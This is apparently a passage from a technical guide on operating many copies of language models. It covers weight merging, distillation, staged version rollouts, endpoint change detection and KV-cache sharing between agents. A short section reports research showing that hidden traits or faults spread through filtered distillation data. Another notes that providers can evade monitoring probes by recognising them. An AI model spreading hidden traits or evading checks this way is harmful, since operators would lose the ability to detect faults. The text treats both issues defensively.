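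The comparison with ordinary training has a similar limit. The loss stayed slightly above that of a reference run on a reliable cluster, which shows that the unreliable nodes did little harm. But the reference run averaged just as rarely, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of rare averaging. The reference run also stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The replicas drifted apart slightly more than their average moved between snapshots, which Avraham and colleagues take as a sign that averaging every 10 steps might have worked better. In separate tests with a model of one billion weights, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of nodes took part in the averaging, and it recovered after the organizers removed the failing nodes.

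### Averaging copies that trained apart for long

Averaging can fail completely if the copies have never shared a starting point. The two-unit network from the first section and its twin with the units swapped both compute x, but each weight in one is the negative of the corresponding weight in the other. Their average therefore has all weights equal to zero and outputs 0 for every input. Swapping the twin's units back before averaging makes the two sets of weights identical, so the average still computes x.

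The *loss barrier*, which Kwok and colleagues also used, measures this kind of failure. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, define it for two copies with weights A and B as

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½[L(A) + L(B)]

where L is the loss and λ runs from 0 to 1, so the formula takes the worst point on the straight line between the copies. If the barrier is close to zero, the copies have *linear mode connectivity*, and every mixture of their weights works about as well as the copies themselves.

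The mixture of the two-unit network and its twin computes (1 − 2λ)²x, so the output is x/4 at λ = 1/4 and 0 at λ = 1/2. If the task is to output x for the inputs 3 and −2, the mean squared error is 0 at both ends and (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 6.5.

Definitions of the barrier vary slightly, which matters if the copies aren't equally good. Suppose the loss rises in a straight line from 1 at A to 3 at B. The formula above gives a barrier of 3 − 2 = 1, while Kwok and colleagues' definition, the rise above that straight line, gives 0.

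Starting two copies from the same weights doesn't guarantee a low barrier between them. Hepburn and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from the same starting weights with matched randomness, but gave each copy a different half of the data. With small batches, the pairs developed barriers even when both halves had the same mix of labels, except in networks with a single hidden layer. Larger batches or lower learning rates reduced the barriers but did not always remove them. Unequal mixes of labels were especially harmful for ResNets, a common type of image network.

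In some of their results, the mixed network's accuracy was up to 15% lower even though the barrier was only 0.1 to 1, so it's worth checking accuracy as well as loss. Similarity between weights also poorly predicted whether averaging would work. Some simple networks had nearly unrelated weights but no barrier, while some deep networks had very similar weights and a clear barrier.

### Matching the units first

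*Permutation matching* is meant to undo differences in the order of units before averaging. One common version feeds the same inputs to both copies and records each unit's activations. In each layer, it then looks for the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total correlation between their activations. It reorders the second copy's units to match this pairing, moving their incoming and outgoing weights with them.

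In the two-unit example, the twin's units have the same activation patterns as the original's but with their positions swapped, so the method pairs them correctly and the averaged model works.

According to Hepburn and colleagues, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that networks from separate training runs would mostly be linearly connected if one could find the right reordering, and Ainsworth and colleagues then proposed practical ways to search for it. If the conjecture held in general, an operator could merge any two copies of the same design, but in practice matching fails for several reasons.

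Reordering units can't fix other differences between copies. In the rescaled network from the first section, one unit has an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1. Its units are already in the right order, but averaging it with the original network gives that unit weights of 5.5 and 0.55, which turn a positive x into 3.025x instead of x. Somebody would have to undo the rescaling before averaging. If one copy computes a feature in one unit and the other spreads it over several, no one-to-one match between units is correct.

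Even well-matched units are rarely identical, so averaging them reduces the variance of their activations. If two units vary equally and have a correlation of 0.4, their average has only (1 + 0.4)/2 = 70% of the variance of either unit. This loss can build up from layer to layer. Jordan and colleagues reduced it by restoring the normal variance of the activations after averaging. Entezari and colleagues also found much larger barriers in deeper networks.

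Finally, the copies may have learned different functions, as Kwok and colleagues suspected when matching didn't lower the barriers between their networks. Reordering the units can't make two such networks respond the same way to an unusual input.

### Merging fine-tuned copies

Merging works best for copies fine-tuned from the same base model, because their units still correspond and their weights have usually moved only a little. Douillard and colleagues report that Wortsman and colleagues got good models by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one network.

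Jovanović and colleagues reason that if weight changes are small enough, their effects on the activations are roughly proportional to their size, so averaging the changes also averages their effects. The approximation breaks down for large changes because weights in different layers multiply each other.

In a network with one hidden unit, averaging the weights of two copies works well after small changes but not after large ones. The network computes u · v · x for positive x, and the base model has u = v = 1. If training changes u to 1.1 in one copy and v to 1.1 in the other, both compute 1.1x. Averaging their weights gives u = v = 1.05, so the merged network computes 1.1025x, which is almost the same. If training instead changes u to 3 in one copy and v to 3 in the other, both compute 3x, but the merged network has u = v = 2 and computes 4x.

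Averaging also weakens what only one copy has learned. Suppose one customer-service copy learns a new refund rule through a change of 0.4 in one weight, and nine others don't change that weight. The average keeps a change of 0.04, which may be too small to affect any answer. Adding the changes instead of averaging them would preserve the rule, but it would also multiply any change that several copies share. If copies moved a weight in opposite directions, neither method keeps both changes.

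Some merging methods therefore delete part of the changes first. DARE deletes changes at random and scales up the rest, while TIES-Merging deletes small changes and resolves cases where copies changed the same weight in opposite directions. These methods may not suit copies that merge repeatedly. Douillard and colleagues found that compressing outer gradients by setting some values to zero gave clearly worse results than using four-bit numbers, especially when they chose the values at random. TIES-style deletion also did worse in early tests, although they think it might help with more workers.

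Fine-tuned copies can still have barriers between them, as Kwok and colleagues found with BERT, so an operator should test points along the line between the copies before using the average. The operator should also test the merged model separately on the critical cases, because two copies can refuse a dangerous request for different reasons, and a model halfway between them may have only a weak version of each reason.

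Sometimes it's better to keep the copies separate and average their outputs. This needs no matching and avoids barriers, but the operator has to run every copy for each request. The gain depends on the copies making different mistakes. Hepburn and colleagues found that linearly connected copies more often made the same mistakes, so averaging helps less with the copies that are easiest to merge.

### Copies that keep learning at different sites

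Suppose a company has one copy learning from customers in Germany and another from customers in Japan, and merges them every few months. This is federated averaging with a very large H and different data. In the earlier example, that combination moved the shared weight from −0.6 to 0. The DiLoCo and Agora results only weakly support such a plan, because their workers learned from similar text and synchronized at least every few hundred steps.

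Mirzadeh and colleagues, as Hepburn and colleagues report, found that a network trained on several tasks in sequence was linearly connected to one trained on all of them together. This gives some reason for optimism, because it means that a straight path through weight space can lead from a copy that learned its tasks one at a time to a good joint solution without a large rise in loss. But it doesn't establish that two copies trained on different tasks are connected to each other, or that the midpoint between their weights is the joint solution.

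The company could reduce the risk by merging more often, lowering the learning rate, and restarting training at both sites from the merged weights after each merge. It should also keep a sample of each site's data, so it can check whether a merge has damaged something that only one site's copy had learned and, if so, train the merged model briefly on both samples.

### Distillation and hidden traits

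*Distillation* trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's answers or token probabilities. If one teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and another gives it 80%, the student's target could be 70%. Because distillation uses the teachers' outputs instead of their weights, the teachers' units can be in any order, and the models can even have different designs.

Distillation requires another round of training, and the student learns only from the inputs the operator chooses. If those inputs include no requests in a rare language, the student may handle such requests differently from both teachers.

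Distillation can also transfer traits that the operator did not intend to pass on. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to remove any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student acquired the trait too. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

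A model with two weights, p and q, shows how this could happen. Its number-writing output is p and its "likes owls" output is p + q, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises both weights to 1, so its number output also changes from 0 to 1. A student that starts with the same weights then learns to match the teacher's number output. This raises its p to 1, which also raises its owl output to 1, although nobody trained it on owls.

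A network with a different starting point may share weights between the two outputs in another way. If its owl output were q − p, training it to match the same numbers would lower that output to −1. Training on the numbers passes on the trait only to a student in which changing the same weights has the same side effects.

Copies of one model nearly always share a base model, which makes hidden transfer most likely. If one copy has developed a fault and an operator trains the others on its answers, the fault could spread even if every answer looks harmless, so reading or filtering the answers isn't enough protection. The operator can check for a transferred fault by comparing the student with a copy that didn't receive this training, using critical cases unrelated to the training text. Using a teacher with a different base model makes transfer less likely. Merging poses the same risk more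 obviously, because it copies part of every weight change, whether or not anyone knows what the change does.

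## Updating copies in service and checking that they still match

Every node has to receive the new weights, but switching all the nodes at once would expose every user to any fault in them, so operators usually release in stages. They might send 1% of requests to the new version, then 10%, then 50%, checking for problems before each increase. Until the rollout is complete, both the old and new versions serve users.

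A *version* here means the weights and everything else that can change an answer, including the tokenizer, the serving and sampling software, the default settings, and the *system prompt*, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model.

### Two versions in one task

If a router independently sends each request to the new version with 10% probability, an agent that calls the model 20 times during a task has an 88% chance of getting responses from both versions (1 − 0.9²⁰ − 0.1²⁰). At 50%, this is almost certain.

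Switching versions in the middle of a conversation can cause errors even if both versions work well on their own. The old version might write "refund due 03/04" in its notes, meaning April 3, and the new version might read that as March 4. The new version also has to reprocess the whole conversation, because it generally can't use the old version's KV cache.

The operator can avoid this by choosing a version once per session. At the 10% stage, one session in ten runs entirely on the new version. If that version is faulty, its users get the fault in every reply, as Anthropic's sticky routing showed. But their complaints are easier to trace if the operator logs which version served each session. The operator also has to keep the old version in service until its last session ends, which can take days for a long agent task.

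### Stored vectors from the old version

An update can also make data that the old version produced unusable. Many applications use a model to turn each document into a list of numbers, called an *embedding* or vector, and store that list. To search, the application turns the user's question into a vector the same way and finds the stored vectors that have the highest dot product with it.

For example, the old version encodes the refund policy as (1, 0) and the shipping policy as (0, 1). It encodes "How do I get my money back?" as (0.9, 0.1), which scores 0.9 against the refund policy and 0.1 against the shipping policy. The new version has learned the same distinction with its two units in the opposite order. It encodes the question as (0.1, 0.9), so a search through the old vectors returns the shipping policy, also with a score of 0.9. The search raises no error because the new vector has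 the same number of entries as the old ones.

CKA ignores the order of the units, so it would rate these two versions as identical. Because search needs both versions to use the same coordinates, a high CKA score is no evidence that stored vectors will keep working.

The most reliable remedy is to encode every document again. For 100 million passages of 500 tokens each, that means processing 50 billion tokens, which takes almost six days at 100,000 tokens per second. Until the work is finished, the operator has to keep both sets of vectors and search each set only with questions encoded by the same model version that produced it. Encoding again also requires the original text, which may be gone if the application kept only the vectors.

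Alternatively, developers can train the new version to stay compatible by penalizing it whenever its vector for a question scores badly against the old version's vectors for the right documents. The new version can then search the old store immediately, and the operator can re-encode documents gradually. However, the new version has to keep the old arrangement of vectors even where a better one exists. And if the old version gave the refund policy and the exchange policy the same vector, no search can rank one above the other until the operator re-encodes them.

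The operator can also leave both versions unchanged and learn a map between their spaces. To do this, the operator encodes a sample of texts with both versions and fits a function, usually linear, that turns one version's vectors into the other's. In the example, swapping the two entries does this exactly. Mapping each new question into the old space leaves the stored vectors unchanged, but the search still depends on how the old version encoded the documents. Mapping the stored vectors into the new space takes far less computation than encoding the documents again, but it can't restore a distinction that the old vectors lack.

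The sample needs many more texts than a vector has entries. With fewer, a linear map can fit the sample perfectly and still fail on other texts, so the operator should test it on searches that weren't used to fit it. Re-encoding is better whenever it's practical, because both alternatives carry forward the old version's mistakes. A map is most useful as a temporary measure while the re-encoding runs.

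### Negative flips

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose an operator tests both versions on the same 1,000 cases and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The new version fixes 50 of the old version's 100 errors but breaks 30 of its 900 correct answers. The negative flip rate is 3% of all cases, or 3.3% of the cases the old version got right. This rate can't be worked out from the 2-point rise in accuracy alone, because the rise depends only on the net gain of 20 correct answers. Accuracy would rise by the same amount if the new version fixed 20 errors and broke no correct answers, or fixed 100 and broke 80.

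Existing users notice the broken cases most, because they built their work around what the old version could do. A customer who relies on 20 of the cases that used to work has about a 50% chance of losing at least one.

Sampling also produces apparent flips. If a version has a 90% chance of getting each case right, two runs of the same version will show a 9% negative flip rate (0.9 × 0.1), three times the rate in the example. The operator should therefore compare the old version with itself first, or run each case several times and count a flip only when the success rate clearly falls.

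Developers can reduce flips by distilling from the old version during training, which penalizes the new version for moving away from the old probabilities. Applying the penalty to every question also preserves old mistakes. Suppose the old version gives the right answer to one question a probability of 70% and the new version would give it 40%. A training target that weights the old probability at 40% and the new one at 60% gives 52%, which prevents the flip. On another question, the old version gives the right answer 30% and the new version would give it 60%. The same weighting gives 48%, so a mistake that the update would have fixed remains. Developers can prevent the flip and still fix the mistake by applying the penalty only where the old version was right, but they need to know the right answers to do this.

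The training stage from which an update starts probably also matters. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, models that shared a pretraining run refused more similar requests than models from different runs. An update that repeats pretraining is therefore likely to break more refusals than one that repeats only the later stages, although the experiment compared sibling models, not successive versions. Averaging the outputs of several copies of the new version, as described in the previous section, also removes some of the flips caused by the seed.

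Recent language models show the same pattern in a coarser form. Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's chief executive conceded the company had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing while it put most of its effort into reasoning and coding. His remark shows why an operator should count flips separately for each kind of task, though it can't replace such a count.

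### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

The misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests described in the first section was one of three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. Users began to report worse answers in early August. Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback, and it didn't open an investigation until late August.

| Fault | Began | Models | What went wrong | Remedy |
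|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Requests reached servers meant for much longer contexts | Fix deployed from September 4 to 18 |
| Output corruption | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, syntax errors in code | Rolled back September 2 |
| Faulty token selection | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | Rolled back from September 4 |

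Anthropic gives shares of requests only for the routing error. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 16% on Anthropic's own platform and 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The output corruption didn't affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. Developers using the same model could therefore have had very different experiences depending on where they bought access, and sticky routing widened the gap between individual users.

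The token-selection fault began with an attempt to fix an older one. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. The following August, they traced the problem to the mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic described earlier, rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a bug in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens. The routine was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

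This bug was hard to reproduce. Whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so a prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact routine that was slightly less efficient.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had first tried changes on small "canary" groups. The evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load-balancing change because it looked routine.

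The fault may also have been too small to show up clearly in benchmark scores. If misrouted answers scored 10 points lower on a benchmark, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would lower the average by 0.08 points, and one affecting 16%, as in the worst hour, would lower it by 1.6. A test of 1,000 questions at 90% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.95 points, so even the larger drop might not have stood out. An evaluation sent straight to a correctly configured server can't detect a routing error. Anthropic has since said that it will run evaluations continuously on its production systems, and that it has developed tests that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

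### Later reports

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) described three more causes of complaints, this time in Claude Code and two related products. The API, through which developers' programs call the models, was unaffected, so hashes of the model weights would probably have matched throughout.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce waiting times. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. A caching change on March 26 contained a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to write less, which hurt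 coding quality, and removed the instruction four days later.

As in 2025, the faults affected different users at different times, and Anthropic couldn't reproduce them at first through its own use or its evaluations. According to InfoQ (2026), this was because staff were using different builds from the public, the caching bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the prompt change. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public builds and to test every change to the system prompt more broadly on each model. It also plans gradual rollouts with *soak periods*, during which a change runs for a while before reaching more users.

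Detailed logs let at least one outsider, Stella Laurenzo, compare Claude Code's behaviour over time in far more detail than an ordinary complaint allows. She analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude Code had shifted from researching first towards editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims.

A user may have much less information while a fault is active. When OpenAI opened an incident on October 27, 2026, its first notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), listed three affected interfaces but not the cause or the share of requests affected. "Degraded performance" can also mean slow replies, so users couldn't tell from the notice whether the answers were worse.

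### Fingerprints from repeated answers

An *endpoint* is an address where customers send requests to a model. Customers can't hash the weights behind it or compare activations, so they have to judge from the outputs whether anything has changed.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system for this called Stability Monitor. Every few hours, it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts the answers into vectors. These vectors are the endpoint's fingerprint. The monitor then compares each new fingerprint with a baseline, using the *energy distance* for each prompt:

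energy distance = 2 × (average distance between old and new answers) − (average distance among old answers) − (average distance among new answers)

Subtracting the last two terms removes the variation that an unchanged model would show. If identical answers have distance 0 and different answers 1, the energy distance is twice the excess over the noise floor from the section on measurement. For the two refund replicas in that section, it would be 0.32 percentage points.

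To test whether chance could explain the distance between the old and new answers, the monitor pools them and splits them at random many times. If few random splits are as far apart as the real one, the endpoint has probably changed. The monitor accumulates this evidence over successive fingerprints, and when it detects a change, it uses the latest fingerprint as the new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor on a model they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour. The monitor detected a switch to a different model family, a newer version, different serving software or 8-bit weights at the first fingerprint after the change. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. The monitor raised one alarm per change and none in between, but the tests were short and included few examples of each change, so they don't establish a long-term false alarm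 rate.

The monitor found large differences between commercial endpoints serving the same open model, Kimi-K2. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's creator, showed no changes. In December, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm coincided with a hardware switch after a node failed. The alarm alone couldn't have identified that cause. An endpoint that varies constantly may also have no stable baseline for comparison.

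### Cheaper tests

Some endpoints return log probabilities along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these to make the check very cheap. They send the letter "x", request one token, and record the log probabilities of the top candidates. Rounding makes these numbers fluctuate, so the test compares averages over several requests. In trials on open models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

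The researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details, but one of these said it makes changes regularly.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses *border inputs* to detect changes. These are prompts on which a model's top two tokens have equal scores. If an update raises one of those scores by 0.01, that token's probability at temperature 1 rises from 50% to only 50.25%. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, because sampling divides the scores by the temperature first. If one token were already well ahead, a low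 temperature would hide the change.

The method sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one distinct answer. It then draws 50 answers from each of five such prompts as a reference. Later checks draw only three answers per prompt. An unchanged model that picks between two tied tokens with equal chances will give the same token three times in a row 25% of the time, so this result on a single prompt is weak evidence that the model has changed. An unchanged model would do this on all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time.

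Researchers often summarize the results of such tests with the AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher suspicion score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the AUC and the cost of hourly checks for a year at GPT-4.1 prices. *Model Equality Testing*, by Gao and colleagues, compares two sets of longer sampled texts position by position.

| Test | AUC | Cost per year |
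|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The border-input figure comes from a later trial with more models and a different range of changes, so small differences between rows mean little. In that trial, a temperature-0 version of Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 but cost $67 a year.

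In a 23-day run on 53 commercial endpoints, the border-input test found lasting changes on eight. One matched a public changelog entry about Together AI redirecting requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights. The test doesn't work everywhere. The researchers found border inputs on at most 78% of 131 endpoints, and two endpoints hid the first tokens that the test needs. Leshin and colleagues point out that the operator may also have to search for new border inputs after a real change.

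A provider could defeat either cheap test by recognizing the probes and answering them from an unchanged copy. A provider can also block probes by accident. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token probes there.

All these tests work best when a change affects the whole endpoint. A fault like Anthropic's routing error in early August, which affected 0.8% of requests, is much harder to catch. If requests were routed independently, a check with 15 requests would have an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. A fingerprint of 800 requests would reach one about six times, which is probably too few to shift the overall distribution. With sticky routing, all of a monitor's requests might go to the right servers. The provider can avoid this problem by testing each server directly.

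### Comparison with a trusted rerun

If the weights are available, the customer can run a trusted copy and check individual tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this despite rounding differences. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's finished answer into the trusted copy in a single pass. At each position, the verifier computes which token the trusted copy would have chosen with the same random seed, and how much lower the provider's token scores.

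In the earlier example of seeded sampling, escalating the case had the highest total, 3.05, while looking up the order had 2.7 and denying the request had −0.5. The gap is 0 if the provider's copy escalated, 0.35 if it looked up the order, and 3.55 if it denied the request. Rounding could explain a gap of 0.01 but is unlikely to explain one of 3.55. The verifier caps extreme gaps and averages over many tokens.

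In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. A slightly wrong set-up often still matches on more than 95% of tokens, so the method needs many tokens to detect it. The table gives the AUC for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, the hardest of the three models tested.

| What was wrong | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seed | 0.9999 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
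| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The small temperature change was hard to detect because the honest runs used several GPU types and set-ups, which widened the range of normal gaps. Detection became reliable when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider. Averaging the gaps hid a simulated bug that, on 1% of tokens, chose at random between the two most likely tokens. A score that counted only the rarest, largest gaps detected the bug perfectly with 10,000 tokens, so it makes sense to compute this score as well as the average.

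The verifier also has to decide which differences to accept. One standard implementation of the 30-billion-weight model differed from vLLM about as much as an 8-bit KV cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left that implementation out of their honest baseline, but a customer who accepts it would have to set a looser threshold and would miss more faults.

Tests that compare only distributions are easier to evade. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model, the average probability of its tokens matched the original's, and a test based on that average was little better than guessing. Their own method still detected the 4-bit weights. They also cite a *rank-based uniformity test* by Zhu and colleagues, which compares one answer from the endpoint with about 100 from a trusted copy. It couldn't reliably distinguish 8-bit weights from the original.

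Customers can already audit endpoints for open models at temperature 0, because a rerun then needs no shared seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five providers of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three were further away. Two of these used an older template for wrapping messages, which probably explains much of their difference, so a large difference doesn't prove that a model is degraded.

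A dishonest provider could serve the correct model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one otherwise, so auditors need to check ordinary sampled traffic too. To do this, they need the provider to accept seeds and disclose its sampling method. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

A variant that compares compressed activations detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. But the provider has to supply the activations, and they don't prove that the model generated the text, because the provider could write any text and compute valid activations for it afterwards.

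Outsiders can't use either method on a closed model because they lack the weights, but the provider can, by replaying a sample of its own traffic on a separate, trusted implementation. A fault that removes the most probable token should produce large gaps, so such replays would have had a good chance of revealing Anthropic's token-selection bug.

### A release procedure

1. Give each combination of weights, software, settings and system prompt its own version number, and log that number and the node with every reply.
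2. Before release, run the old and new versions on the same cases. Count mended and broken answers separately for each kind of task, compare the old version with itself to get the noise floor, and have someone read the broken cases. Test the critical cases on their own.
3. Re-encode stored documents into a second index, or test the compatible model or map on real searches. Make sure each question goes to the index that matches its version.
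4. Start with a small, random share of sessions on the same route that customers use, and keep each session on one version. If a session has to move, pass on its full text and record the switch.
5. Let each stage soak long enough to include old sessions and busy hours. To have a 95% chance of meeting a fault that affects one session in 1,000, the new version has to serve about 3,000 sessions.
6. Run the fixed prompts and trusted reruns against every node directly, and also through the public endpoint, since only the second route can reveal a routing error.
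7. Watch for flips in service by repeating the test cases and comparing complaints by version, platform and node. Treat routine changes, such as load balancing or the removal of an old workaround, as releases too.
8. Decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback. Keep the old version, its vectors and enough machines to take back all the traffic until the last stage has soaked, and check that the old version can read notes and data that the new one has written.

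## Passing internal states from one instance to another

When one instance hands work to another, it normally sends text, which the receiver has to read in full before answering. Some systems instead send part of the sender's internal state, usually its KV cache, so that the receiver can skip the reading. *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that reusing a finished cache can cut the time an eight-billion-parameter Llama model needs for a 40,000-token input from 4 seconds to 0.08 seconds. The sender also saves time if it doesn't have to write a message token by token.

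An internal state may also carry more information than a message in words. In the refund example, the pair (1.0, 0.5) gives looking up the order a probability of 64% and escalating the case 20%. The message "look up the order" leaves out that escalation was a serious alternative. A token chosen from 150,000 candidates carries at most about 17 bits, while a state of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. These figures are only upper limits, and the receiver may have no use for the extra bits.

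The simplest way to pass internal states is to communicate activations. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a method that pauses the receiving model at a middle layer, combines its activations with the sender's, and lets it continue. This improved results by up to 27% over communicating in text, with less than a quarter of the computation.

A KV cache passes on more, because it holds a *key* and a *value* for every token at every layer. The receiver computes a *query* and takes its dot product with each key. The higher the result, the more of that token's value goes into the next step. This works only if the receiver uses each coordinate for the same feature as the sender. Swapped features would misdirect the receiver here, as they did the search through stored vectors in the previous section. If the sender's key for the refund policy is (1, 0) and its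 key for the shipping policy is (0, 1), a receiver whose query for a refund question is (0.1, 0.9) draws more on the shipping policy, again without raising an error.

### Identical weights

Replicas with identical weights use the same coordinates, so an instance can use another's cache directly if the cache covers everything from the start of its context. The cache for a passage from the middle of another instance's context has to be corrected first. Many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so if a passage moves from position 100 to position 600, the system can simply rotate its keys by another 500 steps. But after the first layer, the keys and values also depend on the text before the passage, and no rotation can correct for that. *KVCOMM* (2025) reports that the cache for the same text can vary substantially between contexts. The KVCOMM system therefore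 estimates the change from stored examples, and has the model process the text normally if those examples don't fit.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a system for agents that share one model. In one set-up, a planner, a critic and a refiner work in turn without writing text, and then a solver writes the answer. At each step of the first three agents' work, a fixed matrix converts the model's last-layer activations to resemble an ordinary input token, and the result becomes the model's next input. Each agent passes its whole cache to the next.

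With Qwen3-8B, LatentMAS scored 93.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 92.3% for agents that exchanged text. It finished in 543 seconds, while the text agents took 1,739. Over nine benchmarks, this chain of agents was about four times as fast as its text version and 2.8% more accurate on average. Some of the accuracy gains are tiny. On the AIME 2024 competition, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

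Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether the contents of the cache explain such gains. They gave the receiving agent the cache from a different question and left everything else unchanged. If the cache carries useful information about the question, this swap should lower accuracy.

In one test, the sender saw four invented facts linking nonsense words, and the receiver answered a four-choice question about them without seeing the facts. Given the cache from a sender that had seen the relevant facts, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had seen irrelevant facts instead, the receiver scored 23% to 25%, about the same as guessing. When the receiver got the cache for a different question, about 64% of its answers followed the facts in that cache. This suggests that the cache carries content and that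 the receiver often uses it even when it belongs to the wrong question.

On ordinary benchmarks, swapping the caches made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% on GSM8K with either cache. In all seven tests on Qwen3 models, the effect of having the right cache was within 2.8 points, a margin Cheng and colleagues took from LatentMAS's reported advantage over text. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Comparison with a cache of zeros can therefore make the cache's contents look far more useful than they are.

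The receiver also got a perfect score on the invented facts when it received them as plain text. For copies with identical weights, the evidence that passing internal states makes answers faster is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them better.

Sending only part of the cache can lose most of its contents. Cheng and colleagues also tested a method that passes on the cache from 11 of the model's 36 layers. The receiver answered 32% of the questions about invented facts correctly when given the right cache, and 23% when given another question's cache. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) finds that how much of the cache a receiver needs depends on whether it can also see the original input.

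### Fine-tuned variants of one base model

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a variant can often use much of another variant's cache. Liu and colleagues tested eight pairs of models, each pair sharing a base model. When the receiver reused the sender's whole cache, its answers got much worse. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, most pairs lost more than half their score. The answers were still better than the sender's own.

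The researchers then reused one layer's cache at a time and recomputed the rest. On average, reusing the cache caused a large drop in quality for only 11% of layers. These critical layers differed between pairs of models but stayed mostly the same for different inputs, so an operator can find them in advance.

Recomputing only the critical layers doesn't work well because each switch from reuse to recomputation introduces a new error. To recompute a layer, the receiver needs the activations that enter it for every token. Since it has skipped the earlier layers, it must take these activations from the sender, and they are slightly wrong for the receiver's weights. In one pair, the critical layers were 16 to 18, 20, and 25 to 27. Recomputing only these seven would take three switches, while recomputing all twelve layers from 16 to 27 takes one and gives a much smaller error.

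DroidSpeak, the system built on this finding, made reading the input 1.7 to 3.1 times as fast with little loss of quality. Finding the critical layers takes about three hours for a model with 32 layers. The activations at the switch can take up to four times as much space as the keys and values, which adds network traffic.

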